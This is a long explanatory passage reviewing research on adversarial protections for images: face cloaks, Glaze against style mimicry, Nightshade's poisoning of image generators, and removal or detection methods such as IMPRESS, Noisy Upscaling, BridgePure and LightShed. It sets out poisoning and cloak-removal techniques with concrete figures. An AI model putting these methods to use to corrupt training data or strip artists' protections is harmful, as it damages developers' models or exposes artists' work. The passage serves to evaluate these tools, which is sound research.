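Researchers have kept building face cloaks, but many of their published success rates are too high. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how researchers had tested thirteen methods. Since 2022, most had shrunk the whole photo to the recogniser's input size, and the others had at best cropped it to the face. Real systems also align the face, which samples the pixels differently and can destroy a finely tuned perturbation.

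Parlayıcı and colleagues compared the usual test with one in which the recogniser aligns the face, using three modern recognisers not used to compute the cloaks. A standard perturbation prevented a match with the person's own clean photo 40.9% of the time in the usual test, but 1.9% of the time with alignment. On Face++, where Fawkes had scored 100% in 2020, the usual test predicted 72% protection for the standard perturbation, but the measured protection was 13%.

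They recovered most of the loss by computing the cloak through the alignment step, as LowKey had done in 2021 and later designers had stopped doing. Their strongest cloak then prevented 83.9% of matches on the modern recognisers with alignment switched on. They did not retest Fawkes or LowKey. The result shows that a new cloak can still defeat current recognisers whose operators, like the baseline trainer, take no countermeasures. An operator who trains on the new cloaks, or waits, has the same advantages as before.

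Trackers can also do well without a better recogniser if they search repeatedly. In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied a tracker who has one photo of a person and searches the web for more, all of them cloaked. Each time the recogniser finds one, the tracker adds it to the gallery and searches again. Cloaks from the same tool tend to resemble each other, so each recognised photo makes others easier to find. Against this tracker, CLIP2Protect, a leading method that hides the perturbation in digital make-up, protected fewer than 20% of photos. Fan and colleagues then built a cloak that varies from photo to photo, which raised protection by more than 40 percentage points.

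Few people use any of these tools regularly. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the visible flaws cloaks leave in pictures, and they designed cloaks that look like Instagram filters. In a study, 630 participants found these more acceptable than earlier cloaks. Against open-source recognisers, the new cloaks protected about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes. Lagogiannis and colleagues say that such tools are meant to evade, obstruct or delay recognition, and not necessarily to protect permanently. Researchers could measure how long a cloak keeps working by cloaking one set of faces and testing it against each new recogniser as it appears, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with their pictures of ordinary objects.

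## Glaze and the imitation of artists' styles

In September 2022, professional artists asked the University of Chicago group behind Fawkes for help against style mimicry. Anyone could fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, on about twenty downloaded pictures by an illustrator in under twenty minutes on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user did this with the American artist Hollie Mengert's work and gave the model away. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's response, a free program that cloaks artworks before they go online. The group released it in March 2023, and people had downloaded it more than 740,000 times by June.

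### How Glaze computes a cloak

Cloaks designed for faces don't protect paintings from style mimicry. Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey, and both did badly even when the cloaks were plainly visible. A face recogniser's feature vector holds little besides identity, so a small change to the photo can change the vector a lot. An image generator's features also record the objects, their positions and the colours, because the generator has to rebuild the whole picture from them. If a cloak alters all of these features at once, most of the change affects things other than style.

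Glaze gets around this by first making a copy of the picture in which only the style differs. Suppose an artist has painted a harbour in watercolour. The program compares the artist's work with a list of other styles (1,119 of them in the tests) and ranks them by their distance from it in feature space. It then picks a target style $T$ at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile, so the target is clearly different but not the most extreme choice. An existing style-transfer model repaints the harbour in that style, perhaps as a cubist picture, with the boats and quays left roughly where they were. Call the original $x$ and the repainted copy $\Omega(x,T)$. Glaze then looks for the cloak $\delta$ that solves

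$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-\rho,\ 0\big).$$

$\Phi$ is the feature extractor, and Glaze can use the encoder of a public generator for it. The left-hand term pulls the features of the cloaked watercolour towards those of the cubist copy. The two pictures have the same content, so they differ mostly in style. The right-hand term is zero while the visible change, measured by LPIPS, stays below the limit $\rho$, and grows once the change exceeds it.

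A generator trained on these cloaked pictures learns to connect the artist's name with a style between the real one and the target. Shan and colleagues expected even a weakened cloak to help, because a generator's output changes gradually with its features. A face recogniser identifies the person correctly again once a face cloak loses most of its strength, but a style cloak weakened that much may still leave a blend of two styles, such as Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes in a realist portrait.

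### What the developers claimed

Shan and colleagues claimed that Glaze protects against an adaptive attacker with white-box access and plenty of computing power. They surveyed 1,156 members of the art community and asked 151 of them to take part in a longer follow-up. The participants saw four originals by an artist next to four imitations, and rated how well the protection had worked on a five-point scale, where the top two grades counted as success. The imitations were of four living artists, who had supplied unpublished work, and nine historical ones.

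| What the imitator does | Ratings that called the protection successful |
|---|---|
| Trains on uncloaked pictures by living artists | 4.6% |
| Trains on cloaked pictures by living artists | 94.3% |
| Uses a different feature extractor from the artist's | over 90% |
| Sends the cloaked pictures to a commercial imitation service | about 92% |
| Has three uncloaked pictures for every cloaked one | 87.2% |
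| Trains the model to resist cloaks, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with faces | over 88% |
| Adds noise or compression, then cleans up the imitations | over 85% |

Participants could call the protection successful because the style was wrong or because the imitation was bad. In the last row, the imitator added noise to the training pictures, so the generator learned to produce noisy pictures, and these counted in Glaze's favour. The result therefore covered only imitators who damaged the pictures while trying to remove the cloak, and could not show what would happen if someone removed it without damaging them.

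More than 92% of the artists said they would post work with a cloak at the strength used in these tests. A third would have accepted a cloak four times as strong, even though anyone could see it. Shan and colleagues warned, as they had with Fawkes, that a later countermeasure might expose pictures the artists had already cloaked.

### IMPRESS and the argument about famous painters

*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for removing the cloak that exploits one of its side effects. When Stable Diffusion compresses and rebuilds an ordinary picture, the result looks like the original, but a cloaked Monet comes back visibly changed, with some of the target style in it. The method searches for a picture that looks like the cloaked one but stays the same when compressed and rebuilt.

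Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on 24 works per artist from WikiArt, an online collection, and used two classifiers to identify the style of the imitations. An answer counted as correct if the artist's genre was among the classifier's top three guesses out of 39. With uncloaked training pictures, the classifiers scored 91% and 95%. Cloaking lowered both scores to about 43%, and IMPRESS raised them to 87% and 82%. Cao and colleagues also tried to build a cloak that would survive the round trip, but IMPRESS still raised both scores above 80%.

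The Glaze team replied within weeks in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that the IMPRESS experiments had concentrated on painters like Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had learned before any fine-tuning. An imitation of Monet may therefore succeed even if the generator has learned little from the purified pictures. When they ran IMPRESS on cloaked work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the resulting imitations were full of flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on two historical painters whose pictures have smooth surfaces, and it blurred uncloaked pictures. They added that a classifier will label even a very poor cubist picture "cubist", so its score does not show whether the imitation is good.

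They were right about the classifiers, but this also weakens the original Glaze paper's figure of a 96% change of genre, which came from a similar test and was reported alongside the artists' ratings. Their other objections rest on sample pictures from a handful of artists, with no ratings or counts. The exchange did not settle how well Glaze would work if people judged the imitations and the artists were not all famous.

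Shan and colleagues also raised the question of whether Glaze counts as a technical measure under Section 1201 of United States copyright law, which prohibits circumventing measures that control access to a copyrighted work. If courts decided that it did, a cloak could help an artist in a lawsuit even after methods for removing it were widely known.

### Ten artists, three tools and four ways around them

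Hönig, Rando and colleagues ran the missing human study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They tested Glaze version 1.1.1 at its strongest setting, along with Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Mist moves a picture's encoded form towards that of an unrelated image. Anti-DreamBooth, built to stop people from generating fake photos of a particular person, makes the generator worse at estimating the noise in the picture.

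The imitator in this study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures by each artist. Hönig and colleagues tried this without a countermeasure and with four removal methods: Gaussian noising, DiffPure, Noisy Upscaling and IMPRESS++. The first three only process the pictures before training, using existing software. IMPRESS++ extends IMPRESS and needs access to the generator's internals.

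Five of the ten artists were historical, among them Albrecht Dürer and Edward Hopper, and five were living artists whom the generator could not imitate without fine-tuning. For each artist, the generator made pictures from ten short descriptions, such as "a shoe" or "a castle in the jungle". Raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared pairs of pictures of the same subject, one from a generator trained on cloaked art and the other from a generator trained on the same art without cloaks. For each pair, five raters chose the picture with the higher quality and the one that fitted the artist's style better.

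The score is the share of votes for the picture from *cloaked* art:

$$s=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{subjects}}\ \sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbb{1}[\text{picture from cloaked art preferred}].$$

The table gives the mean over the ten artists, with the quality and style scores averaged.

| | No removal | Gaussian noising | IMPRESS++ | DiffPure | Noisy Upscaling | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
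| Glaze | 26.5% | 32.5% | 31.6% | 34.8% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 28.2% | 34.5% | 36.6% | 43.5% | 57.7% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 25.9% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 44.5% | 54.5% |

### What a score of 40% means

A score of 50% means that raters cannot tell imitations of cloaked art from imitations of uncloaked art, so the cloak made no difference. A score near zero means that the cloak nearly always makes the imitation worse. A score of 40% does not mean that the cloak stopped 60% of attempts, because by that reading a cloak with no effect would have stopped half of them.

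Suppose a cloak ruins a share $q$ of the imitations, which then lose every vote, and has no effect on the rest, which win half their votes. The score is then $s=(1-q)/2$, so $q=1-2s$. A score of 40% could therefore mean that the cloak ruined 20% of the imitations, but it could also mean that the cloak made every imitation slightly worse and none useless. As long as cloaking never improves an imitation, $1-2s$ is an upper limit on the share it ruins. For Glaze, this limit is 47% against someone who doesn't try to remove the cloak and 19% against someone who uses Noisy Upscaling.

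The score also doesn't measure whether either picture would satisfy a customer. In a separate check, raters judged that imitations of uncloaked art had captured the style in a little over 70% of cases. In the rest, the cloaked version could win a vote even if it also failed to capture the style.

### From 10% to parity

Hönig and colleagues converted the original Glaze results into their own measure, which is how often an imitation of cloaked art beats an imitation of uncloaked art. In the Glaze study, about 6% of the imitations of cloaked art succeeded and about 4% of the imitations of uncloaked art failed. An imitation of cloaked art should win a comparison only if it succeeded or its rival failed, so these imitations should win at most about 10% of comparisons.

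Their own imitator scored about 30% without any step to remove the cloaks (the mean in the table is slightly lower). The only change was an ordinary training script from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. They had adjusted its settings on uncloaked art and had not designed it to defeat Glaze. The Glaze team's script, which the team shared on request, ran an older version of Stable Diffusion than the one named in the paper and made worse imitations of uncloaked art.

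For Glaze's users, this result is more worrying than the results of any removal method. An imitator who has never heard of Glaze could have picked the same script, so part of the claimed protection against unaware attackers came from the choice of software. Glaze still hindered these attackers, since 30% is well below 50%. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth did better than Glaze when the imitator took no countermeasures, but lost more of their protection when the imitator used Noisy Upscaling.

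Noisy Upscaling raised the typical score for Glaze to about 40%. It took 217 seconds a picture on a professional graphics card, or about 65 minutes for 18 pictures, on top of 40 minutes for fine-tuning. The extra time is a nuisance for someone who wants one free picture, but it would hardly trouble anyone who makes money from imitations.

Hönig and colleagues also considered an imitator who tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each subject. With Glaze, this imitator reached or passed 50% for seven of the ten artists. They describe the results as indistinguishable from imitations of uncloaked art for most artists, which is true of the finished pictures. But the comparison sets the best of four attempts with Glaze against a single attempt without it. If cloaks had no effect and the raters always recognised the better picture, the best of four would win 80% of the time, not 54%.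 A persistent imitator can therefore match what one attempt would give without Glaze, but Glaze may still make imitation harder.

### Who stays protected

The scores varied widely between artists. With Glaze and Noisy Upscaling, quality scores ranged from 12% for one living artist to 56% for Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. Even with the best of four methods, the artist who scored 12% reached only 24%. Another living artist's style score was 56% when the imitator made no attempt to remove Glaze, so Glaze gave that style no measurable protection. Hönig and colleagues found that removal worked least well for artists whom the generator imitated poorly in the first place. Some of the best-protected artists may therefore be safe partly because of weaknesses in the generator that a newer one may not have.

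On the question of fame, Hönig and colleagues conclude that Noisy Upscaling works equally well for living and historical artists, with scores of 43.5% and 42.2%. These figures combine all three tools. For Glaze alone, the scores are 38% for living artists and 43% for historical ones. The gap is wider when no one tries to remove the protection, at 21% against 32%. These differences could be chance, since each group has five artists and results vary widely within it, but they are in the direction the Glaze team predicted. The objection about famous painters is therefore not settled for Glaze.

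The Glaze team also doubted whether ordinary online workers can judge a style. Hönig and colleagues would also have preferred artists as raters, but most of those they approached did not want to join a study that exposed weaknesses in protective tools. They screened their raters with test questions and argue that lay judgement matters because lay people buy art. That argument is reasonable where the harm is a lost private commission. An art director at a film studio may notice faults that the raters missed, so Glaze could offer more protection to artists who work for such clients. A few artists told Hönig and colleagues that the imitations of their work had succeeded, but there were too few for a statistical result.

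Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, have since measured differences in protection between artworks on a larger scale, using 300 artworks and six protection methods, though not Glaze. Under the same method at the same strength, protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on one artwork. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method also tended to be hard to protect with the others. An individual artist can therefore learn little from an average success rate about how well a method will protect their own work.

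### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues showed the Glaze team their results before publication. In a statement on its website, the team confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. But it disputed how useful the method was to an imitator, arguing that it replaces much of the picture with detail generated by a diffusion model, and so removes the artist's own detail together with the cloak. The loss was worst for faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. Art with flat colours and smooth surfaces was more vulnerable, particularly in styles that image generators already reproduce well, such as anime.

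Hönig and colleagues had checked for this kind of damage by running Noisy Upscaling on two uncloaked originals by each of six artists and asking raters to compare the results with the untouched pictures. The raters preferred the quality of the processed version 50% of the time and its style 48.3% of the time. Twelve pictures can't rule out serious damage to particular kinds of art, and lay raters may overlook lost brushwork, but the result makes it unlikely that the method ruins most pictures. The Glaze team later added that the code from Hönig and colleagues gave better pictures than the team's own first version of the attack.

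In its two replies, the Glaze team observed that IMPRESS had trouble with smooth surfaces and that Noisy Upscaling has trouble with textured ones. If both observations are right, an imitator can choose the method that suits the artist, since a style that resists one method may be vulnerable to the other. This helps to explain why the best of four methods did so much better than any single method.

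The team released version 2.1 of Glaze with changes aimed at Noisy Upscaling. It also defended imperfect protection, comparing Glaze with antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although none can stop every future attack. It described the opposing view as holding that nobody should release tools that might later break, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all".

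Hönig and colleagues urge people to develop other kinds of protection and to demand very strong evidence before promoting a tool to the public. They come closest to the disputed claim when they warn that insecure tools "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work". Those artists could end up worse off than if they had been more careful without a tool. The comparison is between a person who trusts Glaze and the same person being cautious, so it does not imply that Glaze harms someone who would have posted the same pictures anyway.

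The Glaze team had some reason for its reading, however. The study's title says that perturbations cannot *reliably* protect artists, but one heading omits "reliably" and says they "do not protect artists from style mimicry". The scores support the title better than the heading.

### Pictures that nobody can patch

In his blog post *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), one of the co-authors, argues that nobody can patch Glaze the way developers patch ordinary software. He distinguishes flaws by how easily someone can repair them. If a web server has a bug, its owners can install a fix that prevents further attacks through it. If someone broke AES, a widely used cipher, a new cipher would not protect the enormous amount of encrypted data that people had already downloaded. Carlini puts Glaze in the same class as the cipher because imitators can keep cloaked pictures until someone finds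 a way to remove the cloaks, as collectors can with cloaked photos of faces.

He concludes from this that it makes sense to delay publishing an attack on a web server, so that its owners have time to install a fix, but not an attack on Glaze. A delay would only have meant that more artists published pictures under a broken cloak, so he and his colleagues sent the developers a draft to check for errors but did not wait for a new version.

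The Glaze team's comparison with antivirus programs is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a beatable tool must be useless, but it doesn't hold for updates. A new version of an antivirus program scans the files already on the computer, while a new version of Glaze can't reach the copies on an imitator's disk. The team promises that artists will "re-glaze their images as needed", but this helps only against imitators who have not yet downloaded the old versions.

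An update to Glaze helps artists more when their work changes quickly. In the survey by Shan and colleagues, over 40% of artists with work online expected to add more than 25% to it in the following year. More than 81% said their style had changed during their career, and half of these were less worried about someone copying an outdated style. These artists could benefit from a better cloak on new work. An artist with a settled style and a few dozen older pictures online gains much less, because 18 of those pictures are enough to train on.

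### Tests of newer versions

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 2.0 on work by Stas Voloshin, a cartoon-style artist who had given permission. The cloaks were more visible than before, but Noisy Upscaling still produced imitations that were almost perfect when judged by eye.

Glaze 2.1 has done better against Noisy Upscaling. In *BridgePure*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used it at the highest setting to cloak twenty of Voloshin's paintings. A generator trained on the cloaked paintings produced pictures full of irregular patterns, and Noisy Upscaling left visible traces of the cloak in the paintings. The update therefore seems to have achieved its immediate aim, though the evidence covers only one artist and rests on sample pictures.

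Wang and colleagues then gave the imitator a few matching pairs of cloaked and uncloaked paintings. Glaze is a public program, so anyone with a few uncloaked paintings can make such pairs by cloaking them. With five or ten pairs by Voloshin, they trained a model to turn cloaked paintings back into uncloaked ones. The imitations no longer showed the patterns, and the paintings kept their fine brushstrokes. Uncloaked paintings are easy to find, because most artists have older work online. The imitator may not even need uncloaked work by the same artist, because a model trained on pairs made from Monet's paintings also worked on Voloshin's. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a likely reason, citing research that found regular patterns in Glaze's perturbations that recur from picture to picture.

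This imitator needs more skill and equipment than someone who runs an upscaler. Wang and colleagues used four high-end graphics cards to train the model for artworks. But one person can train such a model and share it, and others then only need to run it.

There seems to be no published test of the later version 2.2 of Glaze. Evidence about Glaze is thin partly because its code is closed. Cao and colleagues wrote their own version from its published description, and *StyleGuard* (2025), which proposes a competing protection, did the same. Their results may not hold for the program that artists download.

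Comparable tools can still protect some artworks after an imitator has tried to remove the cloak. Kang and colleagues set a threshold at the score where their five raters considered about half of the imitations unusable, because they had lost the style or were too distorted. After Noisy Upscaling, the best single protection method at full strength still kept between 47% and 55% of artworks above this threshold, depending on the automatic measure. That looks like more protection than Hönig and colleagues found, but Kang's cloaks were more than twice as strong as those Hönig used for Mist, the imitator had one picture instead of 18, and software computed the scores. An artist who wanted this protection would have to accept a more visible cloak, and the protection might shrink if the imitator had a whole portfolio.

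### Does a false sense of security do more harm than good?

Hönig and colleagues worry that Glaze may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Whether this outweighs the protection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an artist without any tool would post $N$ works, each of which causes an expected harm $h$ through misuse. A tool prevents a share $p$ of the misuse of each work, but leads the artist to post $m$ times as many. The total harm changes from $Nh$ to $mN(1-p)h$, so it increases when

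$$m(1-p)>1.$$

If the tool prevents 75% of misuse, the artist has to post more than four times as much before the harm grows. If it prevents 33%, as in the earlier invented example after a removal tool had spread, the threshold is about 1.5 times as much. If it prevents only 10%, posting an eighth more is enough to increase the harm.

No one appears to have measured $m$, but surveys allow a rough estimate of how large it could be. Shan and colleagues found that 53% of artists who post online expected to reduce or remove their online work because of AI imitation, or had already done so. Suppose each of these artists would have withdrawn a share $r$ of their work, but Glaze persuades them all to leave everything up. If all the artists have equally large portfolios, then $m=1/(1-0.53r)$, and the condition for more harm becomes $0.53r>p$. With $p$ at 33%, total harm would increase only if the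 worried artists would otherwise have withdrawn more than 62% of their work. If Glaze prevented more than 53% of misuse, it could not increase total harm on these assumptions, even if those artists would otherwise have withdrawn everything.

The estimate probably makes $m$ too large, since it assumes that everyone who downloads Glaze stops being cautious. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, surveyed 203 professional artists. Of the 169 asked what they had done in response to AI, 71% used Glaze, and posting less was another common answer. Some artists may well do both. The survey doesn't show what Glaze users would have done without it. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), a study of artists' uploads, also cautions against attributing artists' choices to the release of particular tools.

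In the inequality, every additional picture also adds the same risk, which doesn't fit style mimicry. An artist with 200 pictures online is already easy to imitate, so another 100 add little risk, while for an artist with nothing online, the first twenty add nearly all of it. False security is therefore much more dangerous for a newcomer, or for someone who keeps a new style private, than for an established illustrator with a large public portfolio.

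Artists post work to find customers, so the decision depends on this benefit as well as the harm. Of those who expected to post less, 55% thought this would significantly damage their careers. Let $b$ be what an artist gains by posting one more picture. An artist who estimates $p$ accurately should post the picture if $b>(1-p)h$. At $p=33\%$, the gain must exceed 67% of the harm that an uncloaked picture would cause. Without Glaze, it would have to exceed all of that harm. Some pictures are therefore worth posting only because of Glaze, even though posting them may increase total imitation.

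An artist who accepts the original study's figure and believes that Glaze prevents 93% of misuse will post any picture whose gain exceeds 7% of the harm from misuse. If Glaze actually prevents only 33%, posting a picture whose gain is between 7% and 67% of that harm is a mistake caused by a false sense of security. Shan and colleagues told users on their website, on social media and by email that Glaze was not a permanent solution, but a warning about future attacks does not correct this mistake if an ordinary training script has already removed part of the protection.

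Artists would make fewer such mistakes if they could find out how well a cloak works on a particular picture. Hönig and colleagues noted that existing tools offered no way to check. Kang and colleagues built a program that applies a short trial cloak and predicts how well the picture will be protected, so an artist can keep a poorly protected picture offline. On one measure of style, it predicted that 48% of the artworks would fall below a protection threshold after Noisy Upscaling. With the full-strength cloak, 33% of those artworks stayed above the threshold, compared with 74% of the others.

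## Nightshade and LightShed: deterring mass collection of images

Glaze protects an artist against someone who fine-tunes an image generator on that artist's pictures. Companies build these generators by training them on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, and any one artist's work is a tiny part of the total. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a second free program, which the Glaze team built to deter this mass collection.

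A dog picture treated with Nightshade still looks like a dog to people, but a generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when users ask for dogs. This damage doesn't directly benefit the artist. Shan and colleagues want the threat of it to deter developers from taking pictures without permission. A website can ask AI companies not to collect its pictures, but compliance is voluntary and outsiders can't reliably check it. If ignoring the request could ruin a model, developers would have a reason to honour it or to pay for licences.

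### How a few pictures can corrupt a concept

*Poisoning* means putting harmful examples into a model's training data. Earlier attacks on classifiers needed to poison up to 20% of the data, which would be 120 million pictures for a generator trained on 600 million. Shan and colleagues noticed that far fewer pictures teach a generator any one concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, "dog" appears with about 0.1% of them, and over 92% of the nouns each appear with less than 0.04%, or 240,000 pictures. To change what a generator produces for "dog", the poison only has to outweigh the clean pictures of dogs and of related things such as puppies.

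The crude way to corrupt an image generator is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. A thousand such pictures made each of four generators produce the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But a developer can easily filter out pictures that don't match their captions.

Nightshade gets the same effect from pictures that match their captions. To make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, the program picks real photos whose captions are strongly about dogs. It then uses a public image generator to make many versions of "a photo of a cat" and assigns each dog photo one of these typical cats as its target. It computes the perturbation as Glaze does, but moves the photo's features towards those of the cat instead of towards a copy of the same scene in another style. One photo takes about 94 seconds on a graphics card.

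Ordinary photos of dogs differ in pose, background and caption, so the changes they make to a model's parameters partly cancel. The poisoned photos all change the parameters in the same direction, so a small number is enough. When Shan and colleagues used Glaze's perturbations for the same purpose, they needed about 800 pictures.

Nightshade's creators tested it on a small generator that they trained from scratch on a million pictures, and on three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, that they updated with 100,000 new pictures. They counted an attack as successful when a classifier did not recognise the requested object or style in the output. This happened less than 8% of the time with unpoisoned generators. Fifty poisoned pictures raised the rate to between 70% and 80%, and 200 raised it above 84%. When they made the poisoned pictures using a different model from the one under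 attack, 200 pictures still raised the rate to at least 72%.

A developer cannot get around the poison by silently replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests, because the damage spreads to related words. In Stable Diffusion XL, an attack with 100 poisoned pictures succeeded 85% of the time on the chosen concept, 76% on the most closely related concepts and 5% on distant ones. The damage also lasts, as a generator trained on 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84% of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

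### From laboratory models to commercial ones

The figure of about 100 poisoned pictures depends on how much clean data the generator is trained on at the same time. If 0.1% of captions mention "dog", an update with 100,000 new pictures contains about 100 clean dog pictures, so 100 poisoned ones would equal them in number. An update with 100 million pictures would contain about 100,000 clean dog pictures, and the experiments do not show that 100 poisoned ones would still be enough.

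In Shan and colleagues' tests on models trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the clean data, averaging 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. If this held for all 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, it would take roughly 4,300 poisoned pictures to corrupt "anime", 12,500 for "dragon" and 390,000 for "portrait". Artists could probably supply the smaller numbers, since they downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. But they would have to poison the same concept, and developers would have to collect the poisoned pictures.

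Shan and colleagues also report that many small attacks can together damage a whole model. After they poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, its output matched requests unrelated to those concepts less well than a 2017 generator's did. The 25,000 poisoned pictures made up a fifth of the new data, which also included the usual 100,000 clean ones. Older poisoning attacks needed the same share. The result is therefore much less relevant to a company with hundreds of millions of pictures than the attacks on single concepts are.

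### The filters that Nightshade passed

Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer knows how Nightshade works and has the surrogate model. They then tried several ways of finding or neutralising the poison.

One filter removed pictures that were unusually hard for the generator to learn, and another removed pictures whose captions didn't seem to fit. Each caught 47% of the poisoned pictures and removed 10% of the clean ones. Of 300 poisoned pictures, 159 got through, more than enough for the attack to work. Having another AI model write new captions reduced the attack's success by less than six percentage points, because the new captions often still named the poisoned concept.

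These are general data-cleaning methods, and none was trained on Nightshade's own output. Shan and colleagues left it to future work to customise a caption checker to catch the poison. The developer in the test therefore had full knowledge of Nightshade but made little use of that knowledge. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already shown with face cloaks that a small network trained on a public tool's output could detect nearly every cloaked photo.

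### How LightShed finds the perturbation

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent for art in *LightShed*. They ran the public protection tools on pictures to get as many examples as they needed, then trained a network to recognise what the tools had added. The network detected 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. They report that LightShed also works against Glaze and other schemes, and that a single network can recognise several of them.

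The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and builds a picture from the compressed version. Most autoencoders try to rebuild the original picture. LightShed's learns to ignore the dog, the grass and the sky, and to rebuild only the perturbation. Call its estimate $\hat\delta$. The program then measures how varied the estimate is by its Shannon entropy,

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

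where $p_i$ is the share of the estimate that has the value $i$. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero. If the entropy exceeds a threshold of about 0.07, the program flags the picture as protected, and it can then subtract $\hat\delta$ to clean it.

If the detection rate held outside the laboratory, artists would need about 500,000 poisoned pictures of one concept in the developer's collection for 100 to get through. With the older filters, they needed about 190. The lack of false alarms also matters, because a filter that discards a tenth of all clean pictures would remove 60 million from a collection of 600 million, including many unusual ones that a generator needs to handle rare requests.

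*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* examines why the perturbations are so easy to recognise. It compares clean pictures with copies treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both, and finds that the changes follow the edges, curves and shading already in the picture and bear little resemblance to random noise. Following existing detail helps hide the changes from people, but it also makes them predictable enough for a network to learn.

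Designers can't easily avoid some regularity, because the poison works only if the perturbation pushes a picture's features in a chosen direction. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, as we saw in the toy model of a weighted sum.

The same study also tested LightShed on 288 versions of a single picture, made by combining six kinds of noise, six masks and eight strengths. LightShed detected 93.8% of the 48 Nightshade versions and 50% of the 48 Glaze versions, rates that look much worse than the original result. Many of these versions had only a faint or partial perturbation, so neither figure is the detection rate for pictures that artists have protected in the normal way. The test is more informative about LightShed's errors. LightShed flagged 77% of the versions with plain random noise, so a developer who relied on it might also lose some grainy photographs.

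LightShed flagged all 48 versions perturbed with Nightshade and then Glaze. Images treated with both tools may therefore be easier to detect than images treated with either alone.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma tested whether a less regular pattern would escape detection by LightShed. They made noise that varied from picture to picture and adapted to the local texture. LightShed had never trained on this noise but still detected it, at a rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade. They made the noise only for testing and did not show that it could poison a model. If someone turned it into a public tool, a developer could train a new detector on its output.

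### Dropping a picture or cleaning it

A developer who detects a protected picture can leave it out of training, or remove the perturbation and train on it. Both defeat the poison, but only the first serves an artist who does not want AI companies to train on their work.

| What the developer does | Does the poison damage the model? | Does the model learn from the artist's picture? |
|---|---|---|
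| Trains on it as it is | Yes, if there are enough others | Yes, but it learns something false |
| Detects it and drops it | No | No |
| Detects it, cleans it and trains on it | No | Yes |
| Never collects it | No | No |

Before LightShed existed, Shan and colleagues wrote that even if a developer could detect Nightshade efficiently, it would act as a "do-not-train" filter. Easy detection helps an artist who wants to keep images out of training, because a good detector makes the do-not-train request enforceable in practice. But the same detector completely defeats Nightshade for someone who wants to punish companies that scrape without permission.

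The argument depends on developers choosing to drop the pictures, but LightShed makes cleaning them about as easy. It has to estimate the perturbation to detect it, so cleaning only requires subtracting that estimate from the image. Foerster and colleagues report that this removes Nightshade's effect. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) describes removal with general image models, which need no examples from the protection tool.

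A developer who can clean perturbed pictures may still prefer to drop them. If one picture in a thousand carries a perturbation, a collection of 600 million loses 600,000, and the developer can replace most of them with similar pictures. Cleaning could leave some poison behind. It could also create legal trouble if courts decided that perturbations count as access controls under Section 1201, a question the Glaze team had raised. Cleaning is more attractive when the protected pictures are hard to replace. If most good illustrators in a popular style use Nightshade, a developer who drops their work gets a generator that is bad at that style, and so has a strong reason to clean their work instead.

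Foerster, one of LightShed's developers, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use tools like Nightshade are "still at risk" of having their work used for training. This follows from the experiments, which show that an AI developer can clean the pictures. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) goes further and says the tools give "only a false sense" of protection. That would be true if every AI developer cleaned the pictures, but the experiments can't show whether they do.

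A developer can also weaken the poison without detecting it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) proposes an image encoder designed to react less to small changes. Its tests include fine-tuning a generator on 10,000 pictures with varying shares of Nightshade. A developer who adopted such an encoder for other reasons would train on protected pictures without knowing it, so the "do-not-train" argument would not apply.

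### Does Nightshade make scraping expensive?

Nightshade does not have to be unbeatable to work as a deterrent. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley disputes the belief that a defence is worthless unless it stops every possible attack. Herley argues that attackers who want money stop when they expect to gain less than the attack costs, so a defence can succeed by raising that cost.

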